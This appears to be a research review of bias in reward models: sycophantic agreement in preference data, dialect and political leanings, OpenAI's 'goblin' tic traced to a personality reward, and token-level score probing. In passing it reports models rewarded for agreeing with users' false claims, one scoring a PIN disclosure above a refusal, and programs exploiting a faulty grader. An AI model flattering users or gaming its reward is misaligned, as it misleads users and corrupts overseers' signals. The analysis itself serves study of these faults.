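Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. In the 90 pairs where the user is right, they choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. In the 10 where the user is wrong, they choose it 30% of the time. Agreement therefore wins 75% of all comparisons, and a reward model that scores only agreement will predict a 75% preference for it in every pair, even when the user is wrong. Yet this model's choices match the annotators' in 75% of pairs, while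 the best possible reward model would match them in only 79%. If a second group of annotators fell for the user's false claims 75% of the time, a perfectly accurate reward model of their preferences would show the same score gap on the prompts where the user is wrong.

Real preference data can lead to both. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. It analysed Anthropic's dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

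| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most clearly where it was least appropriate, so a reward model could become sycophantic by copying their votes. In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so a reward model that learned a general bonus for agreement would exaggerate what annotators wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it. The last two columns differ in subject as well as validity, and unlike the 2023 regression, the figures don't adjust for other qualities of the answers.

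The most direct evidence compares people and reward models on the same answers, and so far it suggests that the models copy people's preference for agreement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers, the reward models chose the sycophantic version no more often than people did. In the test with misconceptions, people and Claude 2's reward model both usually preferred an explained correction, but both became less reliable as the falsehoods grew more plausible. Public reward models favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts, but there are no matching human choices, so the models could have either copied people or learned a shortcut. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, but their proofs rule out shortcuts by assuming a reward model with unlimited data and no constraints on what it can learn.

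Whether agreement with the user is a spurious feature depends on what makes an answer better. If the better answer is whichever one annotators choose, a reward model that faithfully reproduces their choices has learned nothing spurious. But if the better answer is the one that leaves the user better informed, agreement with a falsehood is spurious no matter how many annotators prefer it. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious when it makes no difference to the true reward once the prompt and the answer's other features are fixed, and they note that preference data alone can't fully determine which features are spurious. Judging answers by how well they inform the user is surely right for factual questions, but less obviously so when someone shares a poem and wants encouragement.

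The two causes need different fixes. If the reward model has learned to use agreement as a shortcut, more pairs in which the user is wrong would correct it, provided that annotators recognise the error. If they don't, those pairs would reinforce the mistake, and the developer needs experts, fact-checking or another source of judgement. Replacing people with a language model doesn't guarantee a fix either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an automated judge to reward agreement, and trained a small Llama model against grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed them. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing them. When the values were picked at random, emphasising them sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

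## Dialect and political leaning in reward scores

An answer that is correct in mainstream American English is still correct in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. A reward model that picks the wrong answer more often in AAL is therefore making a mistake, whatever its annotators thought of the dialect. It is less clear whether a political leaning is a mistake, because opposing statements differ in content as well as wording. Researchers have tested for both biases by scoring large sets of matched texts, but it is hard to be sure that the texts differ only in the intended way.

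### The same answers in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models that did well on RewardBench. Twelve were ordinary scalar models and five were language models trained with DPO. The researchers removed the benchmark's pairs that contained code, leaving 1,843, and translated the prompts and answers into African American Language (AAL) using two sets of rules. Ten rules change the grammar, for instance turning "What is identity theft?" into "What identity theft?" Three AAL speakers had checked these rules and found each one accurate at least 91.4% of the time. Ten more change spelling to reflect pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak AAL had rated texts produced this way 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

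All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the reply "1234" higher in AAL.

The researchers also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. Every reward model scored the mainstream versions higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

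Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the reply. This comparison matters most for training a policy, because both replies answer the same prompt. When the user wrote in AAL, all 17 reward models still scored the mainstream English reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on such scores would push a policy towards mainstream English whichever dialect the user chose. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite an experiment by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

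### Dialect or damaged text

The rules sometimes garbled the answers. "Healthy ways to manage any negative feelings" became "healthy wase to manned any negative feelings", and "types of financial crimes" became "tops of financial crimes". These look like errors rather than features of AAL.

The rules also changed some answers more than others. In four of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues list, the wrong answer is a number or a one-line refusal, which the rules barely changed. For example, the right answer to "Divide 45 by 9" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" and scored lower than the wrong answer, "22.5".

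Wu and colleagues' tests with typos showed that misspellings can lower accuracy whether or not they resemble a dialect. Mire and colleagues did not compare AAL with equally heavy random misspelling, so the oddness of the text in general could explain their 4-point drop.

The researchers also tested 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets with mainstream English versions, which avoid this problem. Nine reward models scored AAL higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. Among the 12 ordinary scalar models, five scored each variety higher. The evidence for a consistent preference for mainstream English therefore comes from the machine-made translations. Still, the mixed result doesn't show that reward models are fair to AAL speakers. The researchers scored these texts with an empty prompt, and tweets are unlike the chatbot replies that reward models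 normally score.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten newer reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems written in both dialects. The score gaps were at most 0.25 standard deviations, and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the mainstream version scored higher for algorithm problems and the AAL version scored higher for logic and planning, with no clear difference in maths.

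This experiment and the earlier one measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Elle changed the dialect of the problem and kept the answer the same, so each gap is the difference between the same answer's scores under two prompts. The gaps could come entirely from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which has no effect on what a policy learns to write. They also don't measure how the newer models score answers in AAL.

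*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average score between groups of people for all eight reward models tested. This result has the same problem. The groups' prompts differed, so the averages could differ even if the models treated every group's answers alike.

### Why a dialect might score lower

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models are trained on too little AAL. For the 13 models with public preference data, they ran a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL. The training data had average scores between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. These scores confirm that AAL is rare in the data, but not that its rarity caused the errors. The averages for the 13 models are too similar to show whether more AAL would have helped.

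Annotators might also have rejected AAL answers when they saw them. Mire and colleagues note that people who don't speak AAL often perceive it as offensive, but they did not examine how annotators judged AAL answers in the preference data. Using a language model as the annotator may not avoid the problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), a language model tended to give tweets in AAL lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones.

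A third possibility is that the base model already handles AAL poorly. Elle found that nine base models all predicted AAL text less well than the mainstream equivalent. Their loss averaged 0.56 per token higher on AAL, so the probability they gave the actual next token was about 1.75 times higher in the mainstream text. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that questions in non-standard dialects are harder for a language model to predict, and that language models answer them less accurately.

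Noise can't easily explain all of this. In Elle's tests of finished language models, AAL lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. But Elle didn't train any models, so the experiments don't show that a base model's difficulty with AAL lowers reward scores. Mire and colleagues' design can't rule out any of these causes, or the garbled translations.

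### Training for truth and getting a political lean

By 2024, researchers had evidence that language models shifted to the political left during the training that makes them helpful, harmless and truthful, but it was unclear which of these goals was responsible. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on true and false statements.

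The test for political leaning uses TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair covers one topic, and GPT-3.5 was instructed to keep the two statements similar in style and length. For example, one pair contrasts a call for police reform with a call to give the police more power. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

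Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all leaned left. The larger models leaned further left, but their training data also differed.

Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Pythia, a family of base models, at sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw false answers), FEVER (based on facts from Wikipedia), SciQ (science), and a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In each preference pair, the true statement was labeled as chosen and the false one as rejected.

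The researchers trained reward models on 12 combinations of model size and dataset, five times each on different parts of the data. The average score was higher for left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left. However, the 12 results are not independent, because they share three base models and one set of political statements.

The lean varied by topic. The table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, so negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure is the sum of the general lean in the researchers' regression and the adjustment for that topic. The two groups of reward models use different score scales, so the sizes can't be compared across columns.

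| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

### What could have caused the lean

The truth-trained reward models were trained without human preference labels, so annotators' political preferences in those labels can't explain the models' political lean. Those preferences may still have contributed to the lean of the ordinary reward models.

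Political statements in the truth datasets are also an unlikely cause of the lean. The researchers searched for political keywords and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, and the other datasets had less than 1%. SciQ, for example, included 35 questions about the environment, one of which gave human actions as the main cause of recent global warming. Before training, the researchers removed the political examples they had found, but the lean still appeared. A separate check with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples from each dataset also found little political content.

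Another possibility is that false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model based only on sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it showed a political pattern similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models. But a model this simple would detect extra negations and could easily miss other differences in style, such as tone.

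The left-leaning and right-leaning statements may be poorly matched. When the researchers used a small language model to classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% chance of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements expressed a conservative position in language more typical of the left. Although this could have led the researchers to underestimate the lean, it shows that the two sets of statements differ in more than their politics.

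Many of the statements also make factual claims. One pair contrasts the left-leaning claim that investing in clean energy will create jobs with the right-leaning claim that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. A reward model trained on truth may give a higher score to whichever claim seems better supported, and TwinViews can't separate this effect from a political preference.

The experiment also can't rule out the base model as the source of the left lean. Pythia had already been trained on large amounts of text, and Fulay and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from that text which issues are politically charged. They did not train comparison models on a goal unrelated to truth. If such models had also leaned left, training on truth would not explain the lean.

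Evidence about base models is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models were further to the right and that fine-tuning moved them left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' policy recommendations already lean left, though generally less than those of chatbots. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models (covered in a later section), which makes it more plausible that a reward model's political lean comes from its base model.

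The cause of the lean has not been established, and Fulay and colleagues leave it for further research. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left lean, including a re-examination that found a smaller lean. These studies tested finished language models, so they can't show what happened in the reward models.

### Whose opinions the scores match

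Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of Americans, using 493 questions from Pew Research surveys. Each reward model scored every answer option, and a formula turned the scores into percentages:

share of an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups defined by features such as age, income, religion and political party. Alignment ranges from 0, for the greatest possible mismatch, to 1, for a perfect match.

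The seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Their rankings of the groups were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models agreed most on how to rank income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and hardly at all on groups defined by US citizenship (0.05). One of the seven, UltraRM-13B, had leaned left on TwinViews.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the alignment measure gives higher scores to groups whose members disagree. Suppose a reward model gives each of two options 50%. Its alignment is 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45, but only 0.60 with a group that splits 90–10. This may partly explain why people with more extreme political views ranked low. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar problem with language models, whose survey answers were closer to random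 choice than to the answers of any demographic group.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of the respondent, such as their age or religion, to the prompt. This had little effect, and most reward models matched the target group better without the description.

In a separate test, the reward models scored three continuations of a sentence about a person: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. UltraRM-13B usually scored the stereotype highest. Three other models scored each type highest about equally often, including irrelevant sentences such as "My dog wants a walk". Their even split between stereotypes and opposites is poor evidence of fairness, because they may not process the sentences well enough to detect a stereotype.

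## Goblins: a reward for playful style that favoured particular words

In 2026, OpenAI had to work out which part of training had encouraged ChatGPT to keep mentioning goblins. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward meant to make one version of ChatGPT more playful. OpenAI started with the chatbot's behaviour and looked for its source, whereas researchers who found dialect and political biases in reward models could rarely follow them into a finished chatbot. Almost all the public evidence comes from OpenAI's post, which gives several percentages but few of the counts behind them.

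### The Nerdy personality

The first sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "gremlin" in ChatGPT had risen by 52% after the launch, and use of "goblin" by 175%, though OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

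A few months later, mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, which changed the tone of its replies by adding instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for "Nerdy" described a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that makes goblins about 78 times as common in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT:

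(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. But the concentration doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because the instructions asked for playful language, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may also ask it more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected its training because the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next.

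### Comparing scores with and without the words

During reinforcement learning, the policy had written more than one answer to the same task, and some of those answers happened to mention a goblin or gremlin. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared them with answers to the same task that mentioned neither. It then looked at how the reward signals had scored the two groups. OpenAI gives no formula, but the natural reading of the "uplift" it reports is

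uplift = average score with the words − average score without them

The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

Comparing answers to the same task was right because it cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The audit is also more direct than OpenAI's diagnosis of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI published no comparison of scores.

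The 76.2% is the share of datasets with a positive result, not the share of comparisons won by the answer with a goblin. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the words had no effect on the reward and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. For 32 or more of 42, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. But the datasets probably weren't independent, and OpenAI picked out this signal after looking at others, which makes a lucky result more likely. OpenAI doesn't say how many signals it looked at, and it gives no margin of error.

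OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the uplift. If the uplift were +0.1 in 16 datasets and −0.5 in the other five, it would be positive in 76.2% of datasets but slightly negative on average. OpenAI does say that it gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, which suggests a sizeable effect.

A modest difference in uplift could change the policy a great deal. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin at the start of training and λ, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, then by the formula for the optimal policy, an uplift of 0.2 points would raise the rate to about 7 in 1,000, and an uplift of 0.5 to about 129 in 1,000. OpenAI's figures don't include the share of Nerdy answers that mentioned a goblin, so they can't support a claim as strong as the one in the essay *the goblins are the paperclips*, which describes creature metaphors as the shortcut that the model "converged on".

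It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the words themselves, because these answers were not counterfactual pairs. An answer with a goblin in it probably contains a metaphor and may be more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" and scoring the answer again, or by using the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues developed, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters less for the policy, as it did with length and detail, because training would make goblins more common either way.

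The timing of the answers could also have skewed the comparison. A policy's scores usually rise during training, and this policy was also mentioning goblins more often. If OpenAI mixed early and late answers to the same task, the later ones would have had both higher scores and more goblins, even if the words had no effect on the reward. OpenAI doesn't say whether it matched answers by training step. But this problem would tend to affect any reward that was rising during training, so it doesn't easily explain why the Nerdy signal stood out.

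A more basic reason nobody noticed the problem by reading answers one at a time is that the habit becomes irritating only when it recurs across many conversations. As OpenAI concedes, a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. A reward that scores each answer separately can't detect the repetition, so it keeps giving goblins the same credit however many other answers have mentioned them.

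### How the habit left its original setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions appeared without them. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions even when the amounts are very different. A rise from 2 to 6 mentions per 100 answers with the instructions, and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 without them, would be a threefold increase in both cases. Still, we would expect some increase outside Nerdy if the habit had spread, because the same weights produce every answer and the Nerdy reward did nothing to discourage goblins under other prompts. OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer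 from Nerdy training, and the evidence supports little more than that. Some other change in training could have raised both rates together. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

Playful answers earned high rewards, and some of them mentioned goblins, so the policy began to mention goblins more often. The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, because OpenAI used answers generated by its models as examples. A model fine-tuned on these answers picks up the word "goblin" before any of its own answers have been scored, and then writes more answers that contain it.

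When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no count, so one can't tell how much of the habit came from imitating this data and how much from the original reward. OpenAI adds that model outputs can also end up in preference data. If people or a grader then chose the answers with goblins, the next reward model could learn to favour them too. OpenAI raises this only as a general risk and doesn't report that it happened.

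### An independent test with smaller models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit learned under one prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "Goblin". Each training run used one system prompt, and the researchers then counted mentions of the word under that prompt and under others.

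How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. For Llama, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. But after training with a persona called Playful Mentor, which resembles Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

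They suggest that a language model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. When a training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the default too, and the habit spreads to other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from those under the default prompt. Across four trained behaviours and 15 prompts, this distance correlated with how closely the habit stayed confined to the training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

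Zhao and colleagues measure spread differently from OpenAI, so their Playful Mentor result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's account. They subtract one rate from another, so a habit that is very common under one prompt and rare elsewhere counts as narrow. ChatGPT also mentioned goblins far more often under Nerdy, but OpenAI inferred spread because the rates with and without Nerdy grew in proportion.

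Earlier training can also make a later habit spread further. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt and then sycophancy under a persona, the gap in sycophancy between that persona and other prompts shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through several stages of training, so something similar could have happened at OpenAI. These experiments can't show whether it did, because they used much smaller models trained to imitate fixed examples, without a reward.

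Zhao and colleagues also tried to confine the habit. They added a KL penalty for any change in the model's behaviour under the default prompt, while training it to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant":

loss = imitation loss + KL(original model ‖ trained model, both under the default prompt)

| Model | Penalty | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
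| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but goblin mentions became less frequent with the other prompts too. A developer who wants one playful personality could use the penalty to keep its verbal habits from spreading to the others, but would still have to decide whether the playful one should mention goblins so often. The researchers' only test with reinforcement learning involved programs that exploited a faulty grader, so nobody yet knows how well the penalty would keep a rewarded verbal habit from spreading.

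### The repairs and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The model had not changed, but Nerdy had produced two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, so a large drop was likely. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It made these changes together and did not report results from a model trained after them, so their separate effects are unknown.

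The fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes a user who said the model couldn't stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

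For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports. Wired reported on the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Such an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it for users who prefer to keep the goblins.

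### What kind of reward was it?

OpenAI calls the source of the problem a "reward signal" and doesn't say how it worked. It could have been a scalar reward model trained on people's choices between more and less nerdy answers, or a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. Mother Jones attributes the high rewards to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention any. A month earlier, in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) had warned that reward models trained on human judgements can pick up labelling artefacts and unintended biases. Their warning is general and doesn't identify the Nerdy reward as one of these models.

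The goblin case is good evidence that a numerical reward can favour a feature its designers never intended, and that the feature can then appear in a public product, but it doesn't show that a preference dataset was skewed towards goblins. If the reward came from human comparisons, OpenAI could count how often the answer with a goblin was preferred, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for lists and jargon. If it came from a language-model grader, there may be no preference pairs to count, and OpenAI would have to check the grading instructions or the grader's own bias towards certain metaphors.

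Outsiders usually can't trace a model's verbal habits even this far. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on another such habit, describes an earlier investigation by Juzek and Ward into why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the architecture, the raw training data or the method of choosing each next word was responsible. Comparisons between models were consistent with RLHF playing a part, but they left the question open.

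Other developers have published less about the causes of such habits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence on eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. None of the company disclosures they describe compares reward scores for responses with and without a particular word. Anthropic, for instance, says that Claude Opus 5.5 addresses complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing. Xiaomi gave a more technical account of a fault in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but that fault was repeating the same tool call within a single response.

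## Scoring every word: identity terms, common words and values inherited from the base model

OpenAI checked how "goblin" affected its rewards because the word had already become a nuisance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a reward model's highest-scoring words without knowing in advance which ones to check. They scored every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the results.

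This method, exhaustive token search, is practical only for very short answers. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Scoring each one-token answer takes one pass through the network, so scoring every two-token answer would take at least 16 billion passes.

The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. Of two small models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based one gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom".

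The bottoms of the two lists differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, "Hitler" and words for violent crimes. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to scraps of program code, such as ".assertFalse" at −11.43. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggested that the first list reflected training for harmlessness and the second training for helpfulness. However, Christian and colleagues reported in a later paper that both models had the same preference data, so different training goals are unlikely to be the reason.

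The average score across the vocabulary was −30.4 for one of the ten models and +16.6 for another. The zero point of a score is arbitrary, so comparing how the models rank the words makes more sense.

### Agreement between models, and with people

The researchers took a human ranking from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread", with the question "Which do you rank higher?" The data covers about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. The site has more than 7,300 items, and each reward model scored them as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

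The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between pairs of reward models, it averaged 0.55, meaning two models put roughly 78% of item pairs in the same order. Between reward models and people, it averaged 0.29, or about 65% of pairs, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

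| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Black people | about 202 | 6,591 |

The 0.29 is hard to interpret. EloEverything's users are volunteers who see pictures and answer a slightly different question. Some items had only six comparisons, against an average of 479, and the resulting noise in the human ranking lowers its correlation with any other ranking. The site's data doesn't identify individual users, so no one can calculate how closely a typical person would match the pooled ranking.

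The agreement between reward models is easier to judge, because all ten scored the same items in answer to the same question. Two of them would typically disagree about the order of more than a fifth of the pairs, even though all ten did well on RewardBench and a developer choosing by benchmark score might regard them as interchangeable.

### Low scores for identity terms

Both small models from the same developer gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores as answers to the "greatest thing" question. The Gemma-based model scored "blacks" at −9.25, close to its minimum of about −9.6. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, and only ".assertFalse" scored lower.

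Christian, Kirk and colleagues think the cause is probably harmlessness data. If a prompt in that data invites hateful remarks, the rejected reply may be more likely than the preferred one to name the targeted group. A reward model could then learn the group's name as a spurious feature and penalize it. Hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim".

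The researchers did not test this explanation, and they note that developers' poor documentation makes it hard to link a model's behaviour to its training data. Where the preference data is public, as it is for the Skywork models, someone could count how often each identity term appears in chosen and rejected answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for features of style.

A reward model may give a group's name a low score without associating the group with bad things. In a separate search for bad two-token answers, the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions each paired "Jews" with a programming term. A model that had learned to associate Jewish people with bad things should have scored the word highly as an answer to the "worst thing" question. The low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group. Training on such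 scores could still do harm by teaching a policy to avoid naming the group in ordinary contexts, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues call "linguistic erasure".

"Blacks" and "homosexuals" often sound derogatory as nouns, so a reward model might reasonably score them below more respectful terms. That can't explain why the models ranked the neutral phrase "Black people" near the bottom when people ranked it near the top. But any group of people is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so evidence of unequal treatment has to come from comparing groups with one another. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) is better suited to such comparisons because it adds a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of the same full answer and compares the scores.

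### Higher scores for common words

The researchers also checked whether reward models give higher scores to words that are more common in English. For each model and question, they fitted a line relating a word's score to the logarithm of its frequency. Common words also tend to be more positive, which could raise their scores as answers to a question about the best thing, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

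| Question asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Christian, Kirk and colleagues stress that the preference remained after controlling for sentiment. It clearly did for the "worst thing" question, but sentiment seems to account for much of the preference on the two positive questions. Some results may also have lost significance because the second analysis can include only words with a sentiment rating.

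They compare the preference for common words to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen often. They suggest that it comes from the base model. A language model learns to give common words a higher probability, and some of that may carry over into the scores when developers turn it into a reward model. Common words may also be better answers, since more readers will understand "love" than "felicity", and the regression can't separate these explanations.

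If the leak is real, training would count a word's popularity twice. The policy starts out more likely to write common words, and the reward then favours them again. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 × ln p to a word's score, where p is the word's probability under the starting policy. At the optimum with λ = 0.1,

new probability ∝ p × e^(0.05 × ln p / 0.1) = p^1.5

If the policy starts out favoring the more common of two synonyms by 4 to 1, training raises the odds to 8 to 1, and the rarer word's share falls from 20% to 11%. The researchers suggest that the bias may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots. They did not train a policy to test how the bias interacts with the KL penalty, so that question remains open.

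### Asking for the worst thing

Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that many tokens, including most programming fragments, scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question. A few scored well on both, among them "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". The two rankings were therefore not the reverse of each other, as they would be if a reward model treated "worst" as the opposite of "best". A noncommittal answer is defensible for either question, but its high score is also consistent with the preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in full answers.

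The question also changed whether scores varied more with sentiment among positive words or among negative ones. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words in eight of the ten models. When they asked for the best thing, nine did the same. When they asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher, and the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models individually.

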